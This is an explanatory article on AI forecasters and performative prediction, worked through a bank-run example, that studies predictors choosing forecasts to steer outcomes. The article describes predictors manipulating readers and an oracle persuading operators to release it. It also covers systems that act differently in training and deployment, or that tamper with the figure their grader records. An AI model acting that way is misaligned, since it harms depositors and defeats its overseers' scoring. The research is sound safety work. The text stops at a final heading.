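# Transparency for AI systems whose predictions influence the world

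## How a prediction can change what it predicts

An epistemic AI system, or predictor, outputs beliefs about the world, such as probabilities or answers to questions. For example, a program that puts the chance of a recession next year at 20% is a predictor. An AI agent, by contrast, takes actions such as sending emails, buying shares or changing code. A predictor's output has effects only when someone reads it and acts on it. The older name in AI safety for a capable predictor is an oracle. Oracles have always appealed to people partly because a system that only answers questions seems easier to control than one that acts.

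People act on predictions, and their actions can make a prediction come true or fail. Designers therefore have to decide whether a predictor should account for the effect of its own output. Some researchers want predictors to ignore this effect so that they have no incentive to steer events. Others think ignoring it creates its own dangers, and a third group mainly wants outsiders to be able to inspect both the model and its influence.

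### AI forecasters in late 2026

The choice now matters in practice because AI forecasters do about as well as the best people on short-range questions and cost far less. A typical AI forecaster is an ordinary large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through a long research process. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried one from the company FutureSearch in the summer of 2026. He asked how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. After five minutes of web research, the system gave a probability of 7%, with a four-part explanation and 212 sources, for $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record at forecasting) gave 5 to 10%.

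On 5 September 2026 an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, which noted that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison against ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reported that the professionals had finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. The p-value was 0.935, so the result gives no reason to think either side was better. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the leaderboard.

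The evidence from ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, is weaker. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, judged several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their figures. Good Judgment adds that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, but its point about the old baseline is fair, and the institute concedes it. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem by using new human forecasts each season. Neither test covers forecasts over several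 years.

Most of what is known about who uses the forecasts comes from the companies that sell them. In *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, a co-founder of Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest to buy. The British start-up Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. Lower prices will bring in more users. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes Metaculus's own tool, Autocast, which accepts almost any question.

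Some of these forecasts can already influence the things they forecast. Mantic's customers use its system when they trade, and its co-founder Toby Shevlane thinks that this is "probably already having a small impact" on markets. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecasting American interest-rate decisions relied heavily on market prices. If traders act on an AI forecast, they can move the prices that AI forecasters then use as evidence for that same forecast.

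### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Alexander also asked the same two systems whether the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance and Preseen's gave 2.2%. His own movement had just put its money and energy into pursuing such a treaty, and he admits to a moment of unease, though he did not give up. If the treaty's supporters had given up because of the low forecasts, the forecasts would have helped cause the outcome they predicted.

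The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. He defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour that makes the false idea true. His example was a bank run, which *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes step by step. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws her money. A second depositor sees the withdrawal, comes to believe the same and withdraws too. Each withdrawal makes the belief more persuasive to the remaining depositors, until the withdrawals cause the bank to fail.

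Biggs tightens Merton's definition in two ways that matter for predictors. The first is a counterfactual test, under which a belief counts as self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. This lets Biggs drop the requirement that the belief be false at the outset, which is often hard to apply. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it may make no sense to ask whether the crowd was "really" violent beforehand, but one can still ask what would have happened if the police had held back. Biggs therefore describes such beliefs as "false or arbitrary", where "arbitrary" means that another belief would have created another reality.

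He also adds that at least some of the people involved see a belief followed by a matching outcome and wrongly conclude that the belief reflected the facts all along. This mistake is easy to make because banks do fail from insolvency, and in those cases an accurate belief precedes the failure in the same way. A forecaster's record of correct predictions therefore cannot by itself show whether the predictions reflected the facts or helped cause the outcomes.

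Merton had also described the reverse pattern, in 1936, calling it the suicidal prophecy; it is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. For example, a navigation app predicts that a side road will be the fastest way home from a concert, thousands of drivers take it, and the side road jams. Sometimes people make a prediction in order to prevent it from coming true. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate, then spend money on helping those pupils graduate.

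Machine-learning researchers call all these cases performative prediction, meaning that a prediction changes the chance of the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), includes both the navigation and school examples and traces the term to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", performs an act instead of describing one. Lending is an everyday example of performative prediction. When a bank's model assigns a customer a high risk of default, the bank charges that customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

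### Why a correct public forecast can exist

A published forecast can be correct even if people react to it, as Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg with Franco Modigliani, argued in two papers of 1954. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) gives the core of their argument. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the result once people have read it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, which makes P a fixed point of the response function R. Now take a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote (Simon's subject was election polls). The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. If R is also continuous, so that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the result, then as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the result must pass from being at or above the forecast to being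 at or below it, and the two are equal at the crossing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many variables at once. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is getting the private forecast right, and that publishing it does not in itself make a correct forecast impossible.

Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose that all drivers avoid a road if the published chance of a jam is 0.5 or more, and all take it otherwise. The real chance is 0.1 if they avoid the road and 0.9 if they take it, so no published figure can be correct. If drivers differ in how much risk they tolerate, the real chance changes more gradually with the forecast. For instance, if a published chance P leads to a real chance of R(P) = 0.9 − 0.8P, a forecast of 0.5 is correct.

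A fixed point may also exist that no one can find. Palacio-Vera stresses that the forecaster must know R, including how much the public will believe the forecast, and calls this a stringent demand. Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (as drivers do when avoiding traffic), from "trackers", who do the same as others (as depositors do in a bank run). If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even when a correct private one cannot. The obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility, and their knowledge of the underlying facts matters much less.

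### The bank example

The running example is a bank surrounded by rumours. If no one publishes a forecast, the bank fails with probability 0.6. If a trusted predictor publishes a chance of failure, P, below 0.5, depositors calm down and the real chance, R(P), falls to 0.05. If P is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and R(P) rises to 0.99.

| Published chance of failure | What depositors do | Real chance of failure | Is the published figure correct? |
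|---|---|---|---|
| None | Go on worrying | 0.60 | No figure to judge |
| 0.05 | Calm down | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.30 | Calm down | 0.05 | No |
| 0.60 | Run | 0.99 | No |
| 0.99 | Run | 0.99 | Yes |

The example has two fixed points, 0.05 and 0.99. Every figure below 0.5 leads to a real chance of 0.05, so 0.05 is the only correct figure in that range. Every figure from 0.5 upwards leads to a real chance of 0.99, so 0.99 is the only correct figure there. A predictor that published either would be right. The 1954 argument does not guarantee a fixed point here, because it assumes that R is continuous and R jumps at 0.5, but a discontinuous function can still have fixed points.

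By contrast, the figure of 0.6 is correct only while it stays private, because publishing it starts the run that makes it too low.

A predictor cannot use accuracy to choose which of the two correct forecasts to publish. If it published 0.05 for each of a hundred such banks, about five would fail, and if it published 0.99, about ninety-nine would. Its record would be excellent either way, but about ninety-four more banks would fail in the second case. In that case, most onlookers would probably make the mistake that Biggs describes and credit the predictor with spotting ninety-nine weak banks.

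The numbers are invented and simpler than any real bank's. Real depositors have different thresholds, and no forecaster knows R exactly.

### Scoring a forecaster, and what training leaves open

Developers and tournament organisers grade forecasts with scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief earns the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. For a forecaster who believes the chance to be q and states p, the expected penalty works out as

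(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term disappears when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. The second term measures how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster cannot change.

All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. When it does, q becomes R(p), so the second term also depends on the forecast. A predictor can then lower its penalty by choosing a forecast that makes the outcome more certain, whichever way the outcome goes. Several proposed training methods try to remove this incentive.

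It is also uncertain what a system learns from such a score. Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on or some other goal it picked up in training. Suppose developers train a predictor only on past events, which its forecasts could not have affected. One system might learn to state what it believes, while another might learn to get a low penalty by any available means. Both would give the same answers on past events and earn the same scores. Their answers could differ only after deployment, when depositors start to read the forecasts.

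### Two things to make transparent

People who call for "transparent" predictors tend to conflate two kinds of disclosure. Model transparency means disclosing the evidence, assumptions, structure and training objective behind a predictor's output. Influence transparency means disclosing how a prediction is expected to change, or has changed, what it predicts. For the bank, model transparency would cover the balance sheet and reports the predictor used, its assumptions about depositors, and the score its developers used to train it. Influence transparency would mean telling readers that the chance of failure was 0.6 before publication and would move to 0.05 or 0.99 depending on the figure published.

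A predictor can disclose a good deal about how it made a forecast and nothing about how the forecast might affect the outcome. The forecast about colds came with 212 sources and four stated reasons, including the number of viruses involved and the difficulty of measuring any decline. None of the reasons concerned how a figure of 7% might affect the project's chances of raising money. (Whether stated reasons reflect how a language model arrived at its number is a separate problem.) Conversely, an operator could compare what happened after published and unpublished forecasts, and report the difference, without revealing anything about the model.

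Influence is also the harder of the two to forecast, because it requires a causal estimate. Banks that receive gloomy forecasts probably fail more often than others, but much of that may be because forecasters are gloomy about weak banks. Readers need to know how much the forecast itself raises the risk. AI systems have not yet been shown to answer such questions well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year earlier, found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than at ordinary ones. The institute is now building a test of causal forecasts around Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, one company, Cassi, says that it is confident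 in its conditional forecasts and that it already sells them to institutions.

Even an operator who knows R perfectly has to work out how depositors would respond to the forecast and the note about influence together, because they would read both. Someone who learns from the note that the bank is safe only while everyone stays calm may decide to withdraw first.

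## The case for a predictor that ignores its own influence

Developers want a predictor to improve its score by knowing more about the world, but it can also do so by making the world easier to predict. Some researchers therefore want it to ignore its own influence.

### What the score rewards at the bank

With R(P) as the real chance of failure, the expected Brier penalty for publishing P is

(P − R(P))² + R(P)(1 − R(P)).

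At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the expected penalty depends only on how uncertain the outcome is. Announcing 0.05 gives an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Announcing 0.99 gives 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, about a fifth as much, and no other forecast gives a lower one. A predictor that chooses its forecast to get the best score therefore announces 0.99 and causes the run. It can do this without lying or wanting the bank to fail, because a bank in the middle of a run is easier to forecast than one that will probably survive.

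With slightly different numbers, the same predictor would save the bank. Suppose a panic raised the chance of failure only to 0.90. Announcing 0.90 would then carry an expected penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.0475 for announcing 0.05, so the predictor would announce 0.05 and the depositors would calm down. The predictor chooses whichever forecast makes the outcome closer to certain, regardless of the depositors' interests.

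Sometimes the forecast with the best score is not even correct. If a second bank's depositors react gradually, so that R(P) = 0.3 + 0.5P, the only correct public forecast is 0.6, which has a penalty of 0.24. If the predictor instead announces that failure is certain, the real chance rises to 0.8 and the penalty falls to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The predictor gains by exaggerating because the error adds only 0.04, while the part of the penalty due to uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.16. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), report the general result that a predictor that maximises a proper score may misstate its beliefs even where a correct public forecast exists.

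### Why the choice between correct forecasts matters

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss this worry at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They want to use large language models purely as predictors, because they think predicting well is a simple enough objective to make inner alignment easier than for any other kind of system they know of. But a predictor that can pick between two forecasts, each of which would come true if made, is also picking between two futures, using a rule that its developers did not choose and have not inspected.

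Training on past events does not settle what that rule will be. It does not teach the model to account for its influence, because the model's forecasts never affected those events. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it does not teach the model to ignore its influence either, because the training data include no case in which the model's forecast should have changed the outcome but did not.

With a very capable predictor, much more than a bank could be at stake. Highly predictable worlds are not generally good. For example, the authors note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. The developers at least chose accuracy as an objective. A predictor that had picked up a different goal in training could use the same freedom to pursue that goal, which the authors expect to be even more dangerous.

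The forecasts that come true may not be mostly tolerable, because people might act on a forecast even if doing so led to disaster. Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons. First, such a forecast only has to look good to its readers, who are poor judges of complicated futures. Second, people help bring about outcomes they all dislike when each of them gains by doing so. In the bank example, every depositor would prefer that there were no run, but anyone who expects one is better off withdrawing early.

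Another remedy is to have the predictor choose whichever correct forecast is better for people. Proponents of a predictor that ignores its own influence would rather remove the choice altogether, because developers would otherwise have to define "better" and make sure that the system pursued it. This is the problem of aligning an AI agent, which proponents had hoped to avoid by building a system that only answers questions.

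The danger may be smaller than the bank calculation suggests. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), an essay by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, considers a question with two correct answers, where an event has an 80% chance if the system predicts 80% and a 30% chance if it predicts 30%. A predictor that maximises its expected score chooses 80%, since that outcome is less uncertain. A predictor that has learned only to report its beliefs has no reason to prefer either answer. Reporting beliefs is also the simpler rule, because maximising the score takes an extra calculation that never improves the score on past events. Training may therefore produce a predictor that only reports its beliefs by default. It would still have to publish one of the two figures, and nobody knows how it would choose.

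### The counterfactual oracle

The best-known way to remove the choice is the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke describe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). It is a predictor trained to say what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. As a worst case, they assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and could write at least one answer that would lead its readers to release it from confinement.

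1. The operators ask about something that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random process decides whether to hide the answer. It does this rarely, say once in a hundred questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
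5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome, grades the answer with a proper scoring rule and gives the oracle its reward.

The oracle's reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity being predicted, o is the answer, S is the score, and I equals 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The oracle is rewarded only for erased answers, so its best answer is E(F | erasure), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An unread answer cannot change F, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers.

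For the bank, erasure makes the response function flat. The chance of failure is 0.60 whatever the oracle writes, so writing 0.60 costs 0.24 and writing 0.99 costs about 0.39. The incentive to start a run has gone. (Publishing 0.60 would still start one.)

Training a system only on past events also keeps it from influencing its training data, but randomly hiding some of its answers has a further advantage. Paul Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains this advantage for a closely related scheme. The random draw comes after the system has answered, so any question might turn out to be a training question. If the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot behave one way in training and another in use. A capable system trained only on past events might recognise that their outcomes are already fixed, and behave differently when asked about outcomes that are not.

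Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit, from 0 to 25. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public forecasts did not, because publishing a forecast changed the profit. For a company that would have earned 6, the network predicted 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The only correct public forecast would have been 10.5, but training did not push the network towards it. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic works, but it doesn't test the dangerous case, because a network with one hidden layer could not have manipulated anyone.

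The scheme is slow and expensive. If operators hide one answer in a hundred, they need a hundred thousand questions to get a thousand training examples. They also have to make sure that the hidden questions get resolved. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that to learn whether a medical treatment works, someone must test it even when the forecast was erased before anyone saw it.

Later work extended the design. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argued that it needs no reward function and works for a system that only continues a sequence of data. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the world without readers, so the system has no incentive to influence the real world. *Counterfactual Planning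 in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the world model that the system uses for planning. Operators can then read every real answer, if they can build such a model and make the system plan with it.

### Consequence-blindness, myopia and partial agency

The counterfactual oracle changes which question the system answers, but whether the system is safe depends on how it chooses its answer. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing it. It can still reason about causes, including how depositors would react to a newspaper story or a government guarantee. It leaves out only the effects of its own forecast, so it treats the rest of the world as fixed and has a single best answer.

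A system can answer a hypothetical question without being consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person asked whether Superman would beat Harry Potter, who may choose the answer that will impress their friends even though the question is about a fictional world. Similarly, an oracle asked to predict a world where no one reads its prediction could skew that prediction to affect the real world. They think a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that its design makes it consequence-blind.

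Myopia is a weaker property. A predictor with episodic myopia chooses each prediction to make that prediction accurate and disregards its effect on other predictions. Without myopia, a predictor might accept a bad score on one question to make later questions easier. For example, it might start a panic at one bank because the panic would make next week's questions about twenty other banks easy to answer. Rubi and Johannes note that a predictor trying to maximise its total accuracy would have an incentive to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions, while one trying to minimise its total error would have an incentive to get people to stop asking. Myopia removes both incentives. It does not prevent the bank run in the original example, though, because announcing 0.99 improves the score on that same question.

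Stopped gradients address the choice within a single question. Developers usually train a neural network by changing its internal numbers in small steps, using the gradient to find the direction that most reduces the penalty. If the forecast affects the outcome, a full gradient reflects both that a new forecast may be closer to the real chance and that it may move the real chance. A stopped gradient leaves out the second effect. Training treats the real chance as fixed when calculating each step, then uses the new chance for the next one.

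At the second bank, where R(P) = 0.3 + 0.5P, a full gradient pushes the forecast to 1. A stopped gradient moves the forecast towards the current real chance until it settles at 0.6, the correct figure. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under a strictly proper score, the points where this procedure settles are exactly the fixed points. They prefer the stopped gradient because the predictor's forecast matches its belief and the predictor does not select a fixed point to serve a goal.

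They do not claim that the fixed point will be a good one. The predictor's starting point and search method determine which fixed point it reaches. At the original bank, a forecast that starts below 0.5 settles at 0.05. One that starts at 0.60, the correct figure before publication, climbs to 0.99 and causes a run, even though the stopped gradient removes the incentive to cause one.

Treutlein and Hudson point out that ordinary training on outcomes as they arrive already has a stopped gradient, because the usual calculation adjusts the forecast while taking the observed outcome as given. Reinforcement learning methods that try out forecasts and reinforce those that score well do not have a stopped gradient. Developers can also undo the protection by accident if they try many training settings and keep the one with the lowest total penalty, because this favours settings that produce predictors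 which steer outcomes.

In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski treats myopia and stopped gradients as examples of partial agency, in which an agent pursues its goal through some channels of influence and neglects others that would also work. His central case is accurate belief. When a map does not match the territory, we want the mapmaker to correct the map and leave the territory alone, although changing either would fix the mismatch.

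Demski had assumed that partial agency was unstable, since a system that used every channel of influence would do better and eventually win out. The essay gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose part of a network answers one question slightly wrongly to make a later question easier. Training penalises that part for the error, then rewards whichever parts answer the later question well, including parts that did nothing to make it easier. The manipulative part takes the whole penalty but gets only a share of the reward, so it tends to die out. Demski tentatively concludes that learning from separate examples produces partial agents by default.

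This is the best argument that developers might get a myopic predictor without special effort, but it covers only manipulation across questions. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these problems, objected in the discussion under the essay that a system could still engage in manipulation within a single question. For instance, it might aim for a low error figure in the computer's memory, and so give excellent answers until it could overwrite that figure. Another participant replied that training would more probably produce simpler goals. Demski acknowledges that the argument also does not rule out a system that answers myopically during training while holding longer-term goals.

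### The limits its supporters admit

Supporters of the approach identified most of its known weaknesses. The first is that hidden answers leak, because operators who lose an answer to an erasure still want it and are likely to ask again in different words. If the bank's regulator loses Tuesday's forecast, asks again on Wednesday and publishes the reply, depositors react to it, and the outcome used to grade Tuesday's hidden forecast now reflects a published one. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already warned against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might anticipate it. A strict operator can obey that rule by suspending all questions on the subject until the hidden one resolves. The 2021 planning design removes the reason to ask again, because it hides no real answers.

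Several oracles at once are harder to deal with. Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle on the bank. Each oracle learns from cases where its own forecast was hidden, but in most of them the other company's forecast was public. If the second oracle publishes 0.60, the depositors run, and the first learns to answer 0.99. The second then learns from the effects of that 0.99. The only stable results are both answering 0.05 or both answering 0.99, the two fixed points the design was supposed to avoid. Rubi and Johannes make the same argument about two AI companies forecasting semiconductor prices.

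A comment on Dai's 2019 essay *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* had already offered a partial solution. The trouble arises only if the companies draw their random numbers separately. If they share one random number generator and hide their forecasts in the same cases, each oracle learns from a world without either forecast. This would work for two companies that trust each other. But by autumn 2026, several competing firms were selling AI forecasts, and those forecasts also feed into market prices, so a shared scheme would need most of the industry to join.

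The alternative is to have the predictor imagine a world without other oracles. If it imagines only that it doesn't exist, it may conclude that people would build a replacement and ask that instead. If it imagines that nobody can build oracles at all, its answers describe a world quite unlike ours, and nobody can grade them because that world doesn't exist to produce outcomes. A commenter on the *Underspecification* essay proposed a compromise in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. Rubi and Johannes themselves suggest imagining that the oracle is replaced by a much simpler forecaster that always gives a fixed number.

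In the bank example, the outcome would then depend on the simple forecaster's figure. If the forecaster always said 0.02, the depositors in the imagined world would stay calm, and the oracle would answer 0.05, which would also be correct when published. If it always said 0.60, the oracle would answer 0.99, which would also prove correct. Whoever set the figure would have chosen the outcome, but others could at least inspect that person's choice.

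Hubinger and colleagues tried to get the same effect from language models without special training, by describing a suitable situation and asking the model to predict what follows. For example, the description might state that people had promised to ignore the forecast if a random number came up a certain way, and that it did. They ended up pessimistic, partly because the described event is unlikely, so a capable model might infer that a deceptive AI had rigged the number and then predict a world containing that AI. The model might also predict that other predictors will anticipate its answer and act on it. They are more hopeful about asking about times before the model existed, since a forecast cannot cause a past event, but this does not help someone who needs a forecast of the future.

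The most serious limit is that nobody has shown how to train a consequence-blind predictor reliably. Such a predictor can score well under random hiding, but so can other kinds of system. Dai therefore thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong to call their design safe, and he lists inner alignment among the problems it leaves open. The discussion under his essay describes two systems, one that tries to match its answer to the outcome and another that tries to lower the number recorded by the grading computer. They behave identically in training unless the second finds a way to tamper with the computer. Dai came to think even the first might try to change the outcome to fit its answer. Developers need a system that minimises its error while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, and he calls this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

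Rubi and Johannes agree that consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and that they do not know how to make it more likely. They are more hopeful about myopia, but in early 2023 they knew of no way to guarantee it or test for it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since argued, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on what the deployed predictions bring about, makes a dangerous predictor improbable. Their proof relies on assumptions about how training behaves, and they give only a list of requirements for one essential step, converting raw text into labelled statements. Nobody has yet demonstrated this proposed solution on a working system.

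## What goes wrong when a predictor ignores its influence

A consequence-blind predictor has no incentive to steer anyone, but people still react to its published forecasts. Critics argue that these forecasts can therefore do as much damage as a manipulative predictor's, and that the usual accuracy checks may not reveal it.

### A correct answer about the wrong world

In the bank example, a counterfactual oracle gives a 0.60 probability of failure, which is correct if nobody reads the forecast. Publishing the forecast makes that assumption false. When the regulator publishes it, depositors run and the probability of failure rises to 0.99. Among a hundred such banks, about 39 more fail than if there had been no forecast.

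In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to asking an oracle what would happen if the person asking never learned the answer. People who consult an oracle intend to read its answer, so that premise is false from the moment they ask. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the oracle describes a situation they were never going to be in. Heitzig does not regard influence as a defect, since people consult oracles to be informed and therefore influenced. He is concerned that the oracle chooses between several correct forecasts, and he would rather remove that choice than have the oracle answer the counterfactual question.

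The damage would be easy to miss in the oracle's scores. If nobody reads the forecast of 0.60, its expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If the regulator publishes it, the expected penalty falls to 0.162, because the forecast rated failure more likely than not and failure is now almost certain. A regulator who watched only the average score would think the oracle was doing better than expected.

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Here they happen 99% of the time, so checking calibration would expose the problem. But an analyst who noticed the gap might well conclude that the oracle was too optimistic about banks, and raise its figures towards 99%.

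Nobody would learn that a prediction of 0.05 would also have been true unless someone published a figure below 0.5 and saw the depositors calm down. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats this failure to learn as the core problem with self-fulfilling predictions, including those that do not change the outcome. For example, doctors may withdraw treatment from a patient they expect to die. Even if the patient would have died with treatment, the doctors cannot tell, because a patient whom treatment could have saved would also have died without it.

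### Performative risk, stability and optimality

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical account. It describes a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A distribution map, D, gives the distribution of data D(θ) that results from deploying the model with those parameters. In the bank example, θ is the published figure P, and D(P) is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability R(P). The distribution map is more general than the response function because it covers whole populations and can also represent changes in people's characteristics, not just their outcomes. For instance, a loan applicant might close some credit lines to look safer.

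The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is a single case and ℓ is the loss, such as the Brier penalty. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ*), the data that θ* brings about. Unlike the test for optimality, the test for stability does not let the data change with each alternative model.

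With the Brier penalty, the stable forecasts at the bank are its two fixed points, 0.05 and 0.99. The optimal forecast is 0.99, but only in the sense that it has the lowest expected penalty. It is the worse of the two for depositors.

In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that stability is much easier to check. An operator can collect data under the current model and see whether retraining would change it. Checking optimality requires knowing how people would react to every other model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it, even if a better model exists.

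*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework also leaves out the option of deploying nothing. At the bank, this omits the original 0.60, which is needed to work out how much harm publication did. A hidden-answer predictor forecasts what would happen without deployment. The same paper shows that such a forecast does not minimise performative risk, but that it is stable under certain conditions if each retraining estimates the no-deployment outcome afresh. An operator who retrained this way would keep publishing 0.60 and keep causing runs. Ordinary retraining on published forecasts would move the figure to 0.99 in one step.

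### Where retraining leads

Operators usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the version Perdomo and colleagues analyse, an institution deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the model with the lowest loss on those data, deploys it and repeats. Each round leaves out how the next model will change the data, as a stopped gradient does.

Retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more and 1 whenever it is lower, much as a road stays clear when an app predicts a jam and drivers all avoid it. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0, each of which receives the maximum Brier penalty of 1, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would receive only 0.25.

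They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how much a change in the data or the model can alter the slope of the loss. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single published probability with the Brier penalty, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1, meaning that a change in the forecast must change the real chance by a smaller amount.

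Retraining can converge to a bad result. For a different bank, with R(P) = 0.1 + 0.8P, ε is 0.8, so retraining converges. Suppose the regulator starts by announcing that this bank cannot fail.

| Round | Published chance of failure | Real chance of failure | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.244 | 0.189 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 0.295 | 0.211 |
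| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

Each retraining replaces the published figure with the failure rate just observed. Depositors react to the higher figure, so the bank becomes more likely to fail and the predictor's score gets worse. The process ends at 0.50, the only stable forecast. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it has the highest performative risk of any figure the regulator could publish.

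*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that this can happen more generally. The only stable model can be the one with the highest performative risk, and with a suitable loss function the gap between it and the best model can be arbitrarily large. In the paper's example, this happens when ε is above γ/(2β), and retraining still converges if ε is below γ/β. For a single probability with the Brier penalty, those limits are 0.5 and 1.

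Perdomo and colleagues had earlier shown, more reassuringly, that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is useful when people react weakly to predictions. When they react strongly, as Miller and colleagues point out, the bound can exceed the distance between any two models under consideration, and then it rules nothing out.

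Miller and colleagues conclude that a learner should anticipate its influence, and they propose estimating the distribution map and then minimising performative risk directly. But this brings back the incentive that supporters of consequence-blindness want to remove. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a model can lower its performative risk by learning (fitting current conditions better) or by steering (moving people towards conditions where its loss is lower). At the original bank, the low penalty for announcing 0.99 comes entirely from steering, since the figure would score badly if depositors did not react.

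Minimising performative risk would not reliably help the bank in the table either. Announcing 0 and announcing 1 are both false and have the same penalty, 0.10, but the bank fails 10% of the time in one case and 90% in the other. Although the mathematics shows that a predictor can cause a bad result by ignoring its influence, it doesn't follow that a predictor that fully knows its influence and pursues accuracy will cause a good one.

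### A harmful medical model that looks accurate

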